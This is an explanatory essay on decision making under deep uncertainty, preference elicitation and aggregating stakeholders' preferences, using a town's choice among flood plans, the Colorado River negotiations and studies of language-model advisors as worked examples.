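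Jovine and colleagues also found a limit of weighted sums that would be familiar to ELECTRE's designers. The headphone shopper had a strict budget and several required features, which a weighted sum cannot express because it lets other merits compensate for any failure. When the researchers drew random weights, the top-scoring product was on the shopper's list 5.5% of the time with the strict requirements and 24.4% without them. The version of the system that relies on weights also performed much better without the strict requirements.

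These experiments used models far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems, but a stronger model would not solve the problem with the answer keys. Language models could help in a more limited role, by turning residents' statements into constraints on the weights that residents can read and correct. A linear program can then compute what follows from those constraints. If the model misreads "safety comes first" as "only safety matters", the council can see the mistake in a single line instead of having it hidden in a finished ranking.

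## What changes when the future is deeply uncertain as well?

The residents have accepted one set of scores for the flood plans, but a plan's safety depends on how much it rains. Suppose the scores so far assumed medium rainfall, and the engineers now also estimate safety under lighter and heavier rain.

| Safety score | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Wetland | 75 | 60 | 45 |
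| Pumps | 80 | 70 | 60 |

Wall works well until water runs over the top, while Pumps gets worse gradually. The affordability and habitat scores stay the same. The table leaves out Dykes, on the assumption that Pumps still dominates it however much rain falls.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

If the engineers could agree on a probability for each kind of rainfall, the town would face an ordinary risk, and the advisor could average each plan's scores. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), who study how language models can help with planning, call these model, parameter and objective uncertainty. The engineers might dispute how fast the river rises after a storm or how likely severe rain is, and the residents might dispute how much habitat should count. Bewley's model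 covers a milder case, in which people at least agree on a range of probabilities.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why a risk percentage can mislead when the future is deeply uncertain. (The Bureau runs the large dams on the Colorado River, and DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty.) Analysts usually simulate a set of possible futures and report the percentage in which, for example, a reservoir falls too low. That percentage depends heavily on which futures they include. One set may assume that the river will behave as it has for the past 30 years, and another that its flow will keep declining. Planners may overlook a danger if the real future is worse than the simulated ones, or spend too much or impose needless cuts if it is better.

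### A dispute about values can look like a dispute about forecasts

Definitions of deep uncertainty vary in scope. The Bureau's appendix focuses on the lack of scientific agreement about probabilities, while *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) also includes conflicting priorities. The broader definition describes most public decisions better, but it combines two kinds of dispute that need different remedies.

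Two residents who care only about safety may disagree because one expects medium rain and supports Wall, while the other expects severe rain and supports Pumps. They may accuse each other of having the wrong priorities, although their priorities are identical. Two other residents may both expect medium rain and still disagree, because one cares only about safety and chooses Wall, while the other weights the criteria equally and chooses Wetland.

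In severe rain, Wetland and Pumps both beat Wall on all three criteria (Wetland by 45 to 30, 60 to 30 and 90 to 20). No weighting can then justify Wall, so a well-informed resident who supports it must think severe rain fairly unlikely. To separate the two disputes, the advisor can again ask each resident to suppose a forecast is exactly right, this time for mild, medium and severe rain in turn. If the residents' answers match, they disagree only about the forecast, but if the answers differ, better rainfall data will not end the argument. Some residents may also find it easier to attack the forecast than to admit they dislike a plan for other reasons.

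### Testing plans against many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed asking which actions today will serve our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. Their method, robust decision making, came from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In conventional analysis, analysts get people to agree on assumptions before ranking the options. In robust decision making, they start with the options and look for a plan that people can accept even if they expect different futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

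The method has five steps, which analysts usually repeat several times:

1. Frame the choice. Stakeholders list their goals, the available actions, the uncertainties, and how all of these are connected.
2. Run each candidate plan through a computer model of many futures, often thousands.
3. Find the conditions under which each plan fails to meet the goals.
4. Show the trade-offs between the plans.
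5. Revise the plans to deal with their weaknesses, add new futures, and test again.

The third step is scenario discovery. The analyst marks each simulated future as a success or a failure for the plan, and an algorithm searches for a short description of the failures. One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and trims away thin slices that contain few failures, until failures make up most of what remains. The analyst has to balance covering most of the failures, including few successes, and keeping the description simple enough for people to use.

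Suppose the town will not accept a safety score below 50, and that scores change linearly between the three kinds of rainfall. Wall and Wetland then both fail once rainfall is more than two-thirds of the way from medium to severe. Pumps never fails, and it has the smallest maximum regret on safety (20 points, against 30 for each of the others), although it is the safest plan only in severe rain.

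For the fourth step, the advisor can work out how likely severe rain would have to be to change the choice. For a resident who cares only about average safety, Wall is better if the chance of severe rain is below 25%, and Pumps is better if it is above 40%. In between, the better option depends on how likely mild rain is compared with medium rain. Engineers who cannot agree on an exact probability of severe rain may still agree that it is above 40%.

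An early RAND study applied such testing to climate policy. It compared a carbon tax alone with a tax combined with subsidies for clean technology, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs and 1,611 futures. The tax alone did better only where climate damage was small or new technologies faced few obstacles to spreading. A search algorithm then looked for futures that would contradict this conclusion. It ran for most of the time the researchers spent writing their paper and found none. Such a search can only find futures that the model can represent.

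### Many objectives, and plans that can change

Robust decision making can only compare the plans that somebody thinks of. Many-objective robust decision making, which the engineer Joseph Kasprzyk and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses an algorithm to generate more. The algorithm keeps each goal separate and searches for plans that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Analysts then test these plans against many possible futures. This suits stakeholders who can't say how much weight each goal should get, because they can see what is achievable before they decide what to give up. Four neighbouring cities in North Carolina used the approach to coordinate their water plans even though their goals differed.

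Analysts have often searched for plans using only the best-estimate future and considered the wider range of futures afterwards. The search may therefore discard a plan that is slightly worse in the expected future but much better in a bad one. If the town had searched for the safest plan in medium rain, it would have found Wall and discarded Pumps.

A town can also adopt a plan that changes over time. In the adaptive pathways approach, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed in the Netherlands, planners map out which actions could follow one another and when each would stop being good enough. They choose a signpost to monitor, such as rainfall, and a trigger, the reading at which they will switch to another action.

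Suppose the town restores the wetland now and keeps the option of adding pumps. If rainfall moves steadily from medium to severe over 30 years, the wetland's safety score will fall below 50 after 20 years. Pumps take five years to install, so the council must order them by year 15, when rainfall is halfway to severe and the safety score is 52.5. If rainfall changed twice as fast, the council would have to order them when rainfall was only a third of the way to severe and the score was still 55. Ordering early wastes money if the rain never gets much worse, and ordering late leaves people exposed if it does. The council can postpone buying pumps, but it must decide now how to balance those two risks.

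### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the United States, as well as farms there and in Mexico. In 2012 the Bureau and the seven states that share the river completed a study that used robust decision making. They simulated the river system up to 2060 in 23,508 futures, and found that Lake Mead, one of its two main reservoirs, was likely to fall too low under two conditions together. One was a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year, and the other was an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

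Stakeholders then put together four packages of measures, such as conservation, water reuse and desalination. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A third, with more environmental measures, cost $4.75–5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The fourth contained only the measures that most stakeholders accepted, which limited its cost and its benefits. The states and the Bureau went on to develop the measures with the least regret. Later work on the same model found that when investments were triggered earlier, the system missed its goals in fewer futures but cost more.

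The Bureau of Reclamation used these methods again for the rules that will replace those expiring in 2026. It reports that it tested each alternative in 1,200 futures, combining 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. One alternative would probably let Lake Powell, the other main reservoir, fall below an elevation of 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet over ten years. The lowest ten-year average on record was 11.8 million, from 2012 to 2021. The states can use this result without agreeing on any probability, because it means the alternative will probably fail unless the coming decades are wetter than the recent past.

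By November 2025, 791 people had registered for a website where they could test their own strategies, but the states still did not agree. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) identified the central trade-off between delivering water and keeping it in the reservoirs. In January, it compared five alternatives but named no preferred one because there was no consensus.

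In July the Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026) proposed a ten-year framework instead of the roughly 20-year guidelines first planned. The framework sets principles, limits and a procedure, and the government will normally issue the operating rules for two years at a time. Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with 'draconian' cuts for Arizona*, reported that the plan might lead to a legal fight. The government adopted it on 21 August without a deal among the states (Winslow, 2026, *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*). By then the two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963 (U.S. Department of the Interior, 2026, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*).

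It is hard to tell how much the analysis helped, since nobody knows how the talks would have gone without it. It did give the states a shared account of when each alternative would fail. But a state facing large cuts can accept every simulation and still reject the plan, because the simulations do not determine who should bear the loss. The framework is also only partly an adaptive pathway, because it allows the rules to change but leaves much of what will change, and when, to later decisions.

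### Choosing a measure of robustness

A robust plan performs acceptably across many futures, but analysts measure this in different ways. The Bureau of Reclamation used the percentage of futures in which a plan meets a goal, partly because experts in each subject, from fish to electricity, could set a suitable goal. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month from 2027 to 2060. A plan that misses this level in just one of the 408 months fails in that future, just as it would if it missed the level for decades.

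The measures disagree even about the safety of three flood plans:

| Measure | Wall | Wetland | Pumps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures in which the plan is safest | 2 | 0 | 1 | Wall |
| Futures with a score of at least 50 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Pumps |
| Futures with a score of at least 75 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Wall |
| Average score | 70 | 60 | 70 | Wall or Pumps |
| Lowest score | 30 | 45 | 60 | Pumps |
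| Maximum regret (lower is better) | 30 | 30 | 20 | Pumps |

Jonathan Herman and colleagues found in 2015 that such choices matter in practice. When they applied several approaches to the water supply of the North Carolina cities, they got substantially different plans. The researchers recommended measuring whether a plan meets several minimum requirements at once, and having stakeholders set those requirements carefully.

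In 2018 Cameron McPhail and colleagues explained why the measures rank plans differently. Each measure uses either a plan's own performance or its regret, selects which futures to count, such as only the worst one or all of them, and combines the results, for example into an average or a measure of spread. The more two measures differ in these respects, the more likely their rankings are to differ. They confirmed this in case studies of water supply in Adelaide, a regulated lake in Italy, and flood protection on a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine.

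These are partly choices about values. Moving the threshold from 50 to 75 changes the choice from Pumps to Wall, and the town can't learn from rainfall data how much safety is enough. Using the lowest score builds in the same caution as the worst-case rule for weights. Counting futures isn't neutral either, because the result depends on how the engineers divide them. If they split severe rain into three versions with the same scores, Pumps would be the safest plan in three futures out of five, instead of one out of three.

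An advisor should therefore show the council how the choice of plan depends on the measure and ask which kind of failure it most wants to avoid. Some researchers studying the Colorado River go further and let stakeholders refine their choice of measure after seeing the trade-offs. This helps people understand what each measure implies, but it also lets them pick whichever one favours the plan they already wanted.

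### The dispute over info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures a plan's robustness by how wrong the best estimate of the future could be before the plan might fail to meet a minimum requirement. Let R(q, u) be the performance of plan q in future u, and let r be the minimum performance the analyst requires. The robustness of q is the largest distance h for which R(q, u) ≥ r in every future u within h of the estimate.

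If the town starts from medium rain and requires a safety score of 50, Wall and Wetland are equally robust, because both meet the requirement until rainfall is two-thirds of the way to severe. The measure does not account for what happens beyond that point, though by severe rain Wall drops to 30 and Wetland only to 45. If the town requires a score of 80, it will choose Wall, the only plan that meets the requirement in medium rain, even though Wall falls below 80 once rainfall is more than a sixth of the way to severe.

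The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich argued that this is the wrong test for severe uncertainty. If the estimate may be badly wrong, a plan that works near it may fail in most possible futures. Sniedovich also argued that info-gap theory is just a form of the worst-case rule, applied around the estimate. Ben-Haim replied that the worst-case rule requires analysts to know how bad things could get, whereas info-gap theory does not. An analyst may have a reasonable estimate without knowing how wrong it could be.

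That reply explains why someone might use the method, but it doesn't remove the first objection. If the engineers have no good reason to start from medium rain, distance from medium rain means little. The advisor can check whether the starting point affects the result by repeating the calculation from others. When the calculation starts from severe rain, only Pumps meets even a requirement of 50.

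### Language models as model builders

All these methods need a computer model, and turning what residents say into one takes a lot of work. Pei and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to produce a first draft of such a model in four steps. It turned a written description into a list of variables, goals and uncertainties, described how different stakeholders would see the problem, combined these views into one model, and wrote the program. Pei and colleagues instructed it to keep several goals separate instead of adding them up with weights. Researchers checked and corrected the result after each step.

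Pei and colleagues tested this on two invented problems, one about a town whose industry and farming pollute a lake and the other about a wind-power company bidding to sell electricity. They described the lake problem in full and the electricity problem both in full and in brief, and ran each of the three cases four times. Before starting, they wrote down what a correct model should contain.

The first step needed an average of 0.8 corrections with a full description and 4.5 with the brief one, because the researchers had to supply details the brief one left out. Combining the stakeholders' views never needed corrections, while programming needed between 1.3 and 2.5 on average. In one lake run, the program used the wrong random distribution for natural pollution and miscalculated the level at which the damage becomes irreversible. In the electricity problem, the program handled some winning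 bids incorrectly. The final lake programs closely matched an existing standard version.

The design of the test is a more lasting limitation than the model it used, since better models have come out. The same was true when researchers used language models as analysts. No real stakeholders took part, and the researchers could correct each draft until it matched their own description. They also told the language model which two stakeholder perspectives to use, so the experiment could not test whether the model would notice a group that everyone else had forgotten.

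In the lake problem, the language model also proposed ways to measure robustness that were not requested in the description. These can be useful, but an advisor should present them to the council as open questions before running simulations, because the choice between Wall and Pumps may depend on the answers.

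## When should the advisor ask another question?

Every question takes up the council's time, and many answers would not change the advice. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, argue that an advisor should decide how much to ask based on how much the answers would improve the decision. The advisor should ask another question only if some answer could improve the decision enough to justify the effort of answering.

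### Choosing a question by its effect on regret

Minimax regret, one of the rules for picking a plan, can also guide the choice of questions. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) studies how to reduce minimax regret with as few questions as possible. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) calculates it from pairwise regret, the most the town could lose under any admissible weighting by choosing one plan instead of another. A plan's maximum regret is its largest pairwise regret against any other plan.

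The advisor repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the minimax regret and note which plan achieves it.
2. If it is below a tolerance set in advance, stop and recommend that plan.
3. Otherwise, ask the question that could reduce it most.
4. Remove the weightings that conflict with the answer, and return to the first step.

*RIGA* (2023) points out that if the tolerance is zero, the plan left at the end is certain to be the one the person prefers. The advisor can also stop early if further questions would be too burdensome.

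For the town, Pumps starts with the smallest maximum regret, at 20 points. The table shows how three possible questions would affect that figure.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does habitat count for at least as much as affordability? | Pumps, 20 | Pumps, 20 |
| Does safety carry at least 70% of the weight? | Wall, 0 | Wetland, 12 |
| Does safety carry at least 65% of the weight? | Wall, 5 | Wetland, 9 |

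Neither answer to the first question would reduce the minimax regret, even though the question sounds relevant. Whichever answer the council gives, it is consistent both with putting all the weight on safety and with equal weights. Every plan falls at least 20 points short of the best plan under at least one of these weightings.

The 70% question is much better. After a "yes", Wall scores at least as high as every other plan under all the remaining weightings, so the advisor can stop. After a "no", Wetland could still fall 12 points short. If the council can accept a shortfall of 10 points, the 65% question is the better choice because the advisor can stop after either answer.

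Few people think about safety in percentages, so the advisor can put the 70% question as a choice between two imaginary schemes. The first scores 60 for safety and 40 on each of the other two criteria. The second scores 45 for safety and 75 on each of the others. If every point is worth the same, anyone who prefers the first scheme gives safety more than 70% of the weight.

The value of a question also depends on what the council has already said. After a "no" to the 70% question, Wetland does worst when safety has 70% of the weight, affordability 30% and habitat none. The question about habitat and affordability is now useful, because a "yes" would rule out that weighting and cut the minimax regret from 12 to 6. A "no" would reduce it only to 11.7 and would switch the recommendation to Pumps. An advisor that looks only one question ahead can therefore overlook a question that becomes useful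 only after another has been answered.

Real problems can have too many possible questions to check each one like this. Boutilier and colleagues compare two shortcuts. The first asks a question that halves the widest range of uncertainty about any of the person's preferences. The second considers only the option the advisor would currently recommend and its strongest rival, and asks about whatever contributes most to the gap between them. The second worked much better in their experiments because it avoids questions about options that are no longer contenders.

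Braziunas and Boutilier tested a version of the second shortcut on a car rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible combinations. For nearly every mix of question types they tried, minimax regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Simple comparisons helped most in the first ten questions or so, after which questions about gambles helped more. The users were simulated with randomly drawn utility functions, so the experiment shows only how quickly the method can work when users have coherent preferences. A council may also be unwilling to answer forty questions.

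An advisor may find the right option well before it can prove that it has. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) examines how to choose a policy for a series of decisions. In one experiment, the advisor had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions but needed more to show that the policy was nearly optimal.

### Stopping when the answers are unreliable

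The procedure above treats every answer as correct, so one mistaken answer could permanently rule out the person's true weights. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) describes a method that allows for mistakes. It uses the pairwise comparisons of the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Comparing every pair of 15 options would take 105 judgements. To reduce that number, the program updates its ranking after each answer, then asks the person to compare the top-ranked option with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it.

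The program stops asking questions when it estimates at most a 10% chance that the leading option falls more than 5% short of the best one, or when it reaches a limit on the number of questions. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested this in simulations with 11 or 15 options and three levels of random error in the answers, running each combination 1,000 times. The 10% stopping rule ended between 28% and 70% of the runs, and the rest reached the limit. The rule saved between 11% and 36% of the questions that the limit allowed after an initial set. In the runs it ended, the leader fell more than 5% short at most 9.5% of the time, close to the 10% threshold. But when the program initially assumed that people answer more consistently, that rate rose above 17% at the highest level of error.

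With 15 options, asking for all 105 judgements would have gained little over asking for 45. The best option was identified in 65% to 86% of runs with 45 judgements, depending on the level of error, and in 68% to 86% with all 105.

Two features of this design would suit an advisor to a town. The person being advised chooses how large a shortfall to accept, since that is a judgement about the decision rather than a technical setting. The program also reports why it stopped asking questions. Without that report, a council couldn't tell whether the program recommended Wetland because it was confident enough or because it had run out of questions, which are very different grounds.

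The simulated people all had true priorities, which they reported with random errors. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek say that the main next step is a test with human decision makers, who may also get tired or be swayed by the order of the questions.

### Teaching language models what to ask

A language model can ask about anything, so it needs a way to tell useful questions from merely relevant ones. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with written profiles of people's taste in films. They removed one piece of information at a time, beginning with the most specific, and trained a small model to ask the question that would recover what was missing. The model learned to ask about genres first and about details such as humour or special effects later.

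In the test, a second model played the user and used the full profile to answer up to ten questions. Training raised the overlap between the rebuilt profile and the original from 0.40 to 0.68 on one standard measure of shared wording and from 0.28 to 0.49 on another.

The test rewards the model for learning about the person, whether or not the answer would change a recommendation. A question about favourite directors improves the score even if the same film would come first either way. The test also mishandles missing preferences. When the profile didn't contain an answer, the simulated user was supposed to reply "I don't know", and the system recorded "No Preference". If an advisor did this with a council member who can't weigh habitat against safety, it might record a hard choice as indifference.

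*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the rule that a question should matter to the decision. Its system generates several guesses about what the user means and works out its next action under each. If the guesses lead to different actions, it asks the user. If the best action is unclear even under a single guess, it checks the facts instead. If neither problem is serious, it acts.

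The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Let pₖ be the probabilities of the possible next actions under guess k, and p̄ their average over all the guesses:

- Uncertainty about the user = H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)
- Uncertainty about the world = average of H(pₖ)

Suppose a council says "safety comes first", and the advisor thinks two readings are equally likely: only safety matters, which favors Wall, or safety counts for slightly more than the rest, which favors Wetland. The choice of plan has zero entropy under each reading, but one bit when the two are averaged. All the uncertainty is about what the council meant, so the advisor should ask. If the two readings were "at least 70% of the weight" and "at least 80%", both would favor Wall, and the advisor would not need to ask.

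In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, Li and colleagues classified 19,022 steps at which an agent lacked information. The missing information was about the world in 89% of them, such as a ticket number that the agent could look up, and about the user in 11%. Their system completed 28% of the tasks, nearly five percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took about two fewer steps. The models were small, so the success rate is a poor guide to what current systems can do. The 89% would also be lower for a town whose residents already accept the scores. But the distinction still applies, so the advisor should ask the engineers about rainfall and the residents about weights.

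### When the answers conflict

Suppose the council says safety should carry at least 70% of the weight. No weighted sum fits both that statement and the council's earlier choice between two schemes in neighbouring towns, which implied that safety has less than half the weight.

Mousseau (2005), in *A general framework for constructive learning preference elicitation*, warns against treating conflicting judgements as an error that the person must correct, since views may have changed during the questioning or several people may have answered. The advisor should offer several ways to resolve the conflict. It could look for the smallest set of judgements to withdraw, as in robust ordinal regression, or start with the oldest judgement or the one the person is least sure of.

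For the town, withdrawing either statement is enough:

- If the council withdraws its preference between the two schemes, Wall comes first.
- If it withdraws the 70%, Wall drops behind both Wetland and Pumps. Wetland then has the smallest maximum regret, at 7.5 points.
- It can keep both statements if points of safety are not all worth the same, for example because the hospital stays dry only at a score near 90. The advisor would then have to replace the weighted sum.

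The order in which the advisor lists these repairs could affect which plan wins, so it should show them together. It is less clear whether the advisor should also show which plan each repair leads to. A council that sees the plans may withdraw whichever statement conflicts with its favourite. This would distort the council's views on the weights if they were already firm, but if it is still forming them, a strong reaction to a plan is useful evidence, which is why Mousseau recommends confronting people with the model's results. Mousseau also allows the questioning to continue with the conflict unresolved, which seems sensible if all the repairs lead to the same plan.

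### When the person cannot answer

An advisor may not need to ask another question if the answer would not change the result. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) studies methods that sort options into categories such as "good" and "bad", using a minimum standard on each criterion. In an example with 14 cars, the advisor narrows down the highest acceptable price by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. It stops once it knows the limit is between 17,875 and 18,250 euros, because no car on the list has a price in that range and a more exact limit would not change how the cars are sorted.

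If the person can't narrow the range further, Ersek Uyanık suggests two approaches. The advisor can assume a middle value and show what follows from it, which may prompt a clearer answer. Or it can sort the options twice, once with each end of the range, and ask only about those that change category.

Suppose the council can say only that the minimum acceptable safety score is between 55 and 65. Wall and Pumps would meet any minimum in that range and Dykes would meet none, so the exact minimum matters only for Wetland, which scores 60. The advisor can ask whether the council would accept a plan as safe as Wetland instead of asking for an exact minimum.

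Some questions should test the method itself. In Ersek Uyanık's sorting model, if a car's price is already acceptable but its acceleration and road-holding make it bad, cutting the price further won't make it good. The advisor can describe such a car, lower the price and ask whether the car is now good. If the person says yes, the model doesn't fit how they think, and more questions about where to set its limits would be wasted.

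### Questions that shape the answers

All these methods treat an answer as information about the person, but a question can also change what the person wants. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe the feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about the purpose, topics and style of the feed. The others wrote a second description using written instructions on similar points. Everyone compared the feeds based on their first and second descriptions.

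| Second description | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| With written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Some interview questions uncovered something the person already knew. One participant wanted news about "my community", and the interviewer asked where that was. Other questions probably created a preference. A sports fan who hadn't mentioned tone was asked whether some "fan excitement/hype" was acceptable, and then called a factual tone essential. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some pasted them word for word.

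The interview may also have changed people's standards. Interviewed participants rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did, although both groups had described that feed before they were separated. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting. But people rated the two feeds together, so a better second feed may instead have made the first look worse.

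Popowski and colleagues conclude that people often construct their preferences during the interaction. They recommend offering examples and contrasts, presented as provisional and easy to revise, because people struggle to think of what matters when asked only open questions. They also found that people sometimes gave answers they didn't feel strongly about, which the system then followed too closely. Some interview feeds became repetitive or drifted from what the person cared about most. An advisor should therefore let people mark an answer as tentative or say "not sure", and give such answers less weight.

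Any question draws attention to something, so an advisor can't avoid influence altogether. One way to separate help from steering is to ask whether a resident would accept the cause of a change in their answer as a reason for it. A resident who gives habitat more weight after learning that the wetland would shelter a rare bird can cite the bird as a reason. They would probably not accept as a reason that the advisor listed habitat first, or asked "how much would you pay to save the river?" instead of "how much safety would you give up for it?" The advisor can check for these effects by asking again in a different order or format, since people sometimes reverse their preferences when only the format changes. If the answers differ, the advisor should keep every weighting that either answer allows.

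Asking mainly about the current recommendation and its strongest rival saves time if the council's preferences already exist. If they form during the questioning, the council will spend most of its time on two plans the advisor picked early, and may never develop a view on the third. As a safeguard, the advisor can ask at least one question about every plan still on the shortlist, even when another question would be more efficient. Developers who reward an advisor for reaching low regret in few questions would also give it a reason to press for definite answers, because "not sure" rules out no weightings.

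### Why more questions may not close the gap

Regret-based elicitation assumes that the person has a utility function the advisor doesn't yet know. Each honest answer then shrinks the set of possible functions, and the regret eventually falls below any tolerance. If the person leaves some options unranked, the set may stop shrinking while it still contains several functions.

Suppose that after several meetings the council agrees that safety should carry between 55% and 75% of the weight but can't be more precise. Wall and Wetland now each have a maximum regret of 15 points, and Pumps has 17. The tolerance is 10, so the procedure calls for another question. If the advisor insists on a yes or no, the council will give an answer, the maximum regret will fall, and the record will look the same as if the advisor had discovered a preference.

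The 15 points also mean something different if the council has no true weights. If it had them, it could lose at most 15 points by following the advice. Without them, there is no correct plan to compare the advice with, so the figure only measures how far apart the plans are under weightings that the council finds equally reasonable.

An advisor therefore needs a reason to stop asking other than reaching the tolerance. It can ask the council whether anything, such as a site visit or a firmer price, would help it decide. If so, the council may lack information, and it makes sense to wait until that information arrives. If the council has what it asked for and still can't choose, even when either plan is improved slightly, the advisor should stop asking and treat the plans as unranked.

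## Should the advisor combine the preferences of several stakeholders?

Even if every resident could state exact weights, the town might have no ranking, because the weights would differ from person to person. Suppose the residents fall into three groups, which give safety, affordability and habitat these weights:

- Homeowners: 0.8, 0.1, 0.1
- Taxpayers: 0.45, 0.45, 0.1
- Conservationists: 0.4, 0.2, 0.4

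All three fit the town's agreement about safety. The table shows how much each plan is worth to each group, assuming medium rain.

| Plan | Homeowners | Taxpayers | Conservationists | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 77 | 56 | 50 | 183 |
| Wetland | 63 | 63 | 72 | 198 |
| Pumps | 66.5 | 64.75 | 57 | 188.25 |
| Dykes | 48.5 | 48.5 | 44 | 141 |

The unanimity rule eliminates only Dykes, which every group ranks last. Majority voting on each pair of plans selects Pumps, because two of the three groups prefer it to Wall and two prefer it to Wetland. But Wetland has the highest total when the groups' values are added, because the conservationists prefer it to Pumps by 15 points, while the other groups prefer Pumps by only 3.5 and 1.75. Majority voting ignores the strength of these preferences, and adding the values takes it into account but assumes that a point is worth the same to every group.

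### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any voting rule could meet a few modest conditions. There are at least three options and a finite number of people, each with a complete and transitive ranking. The conditions are:

- Whatever the individual rankings are, the rule produces a complete and transitive group ranking.
- If everyone strictly prefers A to B, so does the group.
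- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B.

Arrow proved that a rule can meet all three conditions only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that the group always adopts one particular person's strict preferences. Majority voting ranks the plans clearly for these three groups, but it fails the first condition because it produced a cycle for Ana, Ben and Cleo. The theorem doesn't apply to adding up values, because that uses more than rankings.

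The unanimity rule avoids dictatorship by leaving gaps in the group's ranking. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) explains that Arrow's theorem does not apply to incomplete rankings in general. But it also describes a 2009 result by Pini and colleagues that dictatorship is again the only possibility if rankings may have gaps but must contain an option at least as good as all the others, or one at least as bad as all the others. An advisor can therefore avoid dictatorship by offering a shortlist, but not by always naming a winner and leaving gaps only lower in the ranking.

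John Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result in 1955 by assuming that people can rank lotteries as well as certain outcomes. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state it precisely. Each person i ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function uᵢ, and society does the same with a function u₀. Suppose society places one lottery at least as high as another whenever every individual does. This holds exactly when

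u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where γ is a constant and none of the weights θ is negative.

The theorem gives the form of the rule but doesn't determine the weights. In the flood example, weighting the three groups equally gives safety 55% of the weight, affordability 25% and habitat 20%, and Wetland wins. If homeowners get 60% of the weight and the other groups 20% each, Wall wins. If taxpayers get 60%, homeowners 30% and conservationists 10%, Pumps wins. An advisor that cites Harsanyi in support of Wetland still has to justify weighting the groups equally.

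Harsanyi's lotteries also have known probabilities. Danan and colleagues cite later results showing that this kind of aggregation is impossible when people hold different beliefs. If the groups disagree about rainfall as well as weights, the advisor can't just add up their expected values.

### When individuals are undecided too

Danan and colleagues show that a version of Harsanyi's theorem holds even when each person has a set of utility functions instead of just one. If society respects unanimous preferences and a technical condition is met, each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) prove a more general theorem that also allows preferences to change abruptly when the odds change slightly.

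Society's ranking can have more or fewer gaps than the individuals' rankings. At one extreme, everyone has a complete ranking and society follows the unanimity rule, which leaves a gap wherever people disagree. At the other, everyone is undecided and society still has a complete ranking.

The second case is a concern for anyone who relies on an advisor. Suppose every resident thinks safety should carry between 55% and 75% of the weight and can't be more precise. If the advisor splits the remaining weight equally, it could choose 60% for safety and recommend Wetland, or choose 70% and recommend Wall. Both choices respect every unanimous preference, but each ranks plans that no resident can rank.

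*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* proposes a second principle to prevent this. If no individual considers A at least as good as B, society shouldn't either. The principle applies even when some people prefer B and the rest are undecided, where the usual unanimity principle has no effect. If everyone agrees about at least one pair of outcomes, the two principles together require that when all members of a society share the same set of utility functions, the society keeps that whole set. The advisor would then have to leave Wall and Wetland unranked. This seems right if the residents' indecision is a considered view, but it also means that the advisor can't resolve their indecision by aggregating their preferences.

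### Choosing from a partial ranking

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people can often choose well from a partial ranking. They need an option that no available alternative beats, even if they cannot compare it with all of them. In the old story, Buridan's ass starved because it could not rank two haystacks, although either was better than starving. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen similarly argues that people can agree to remove a clear injustice without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be.

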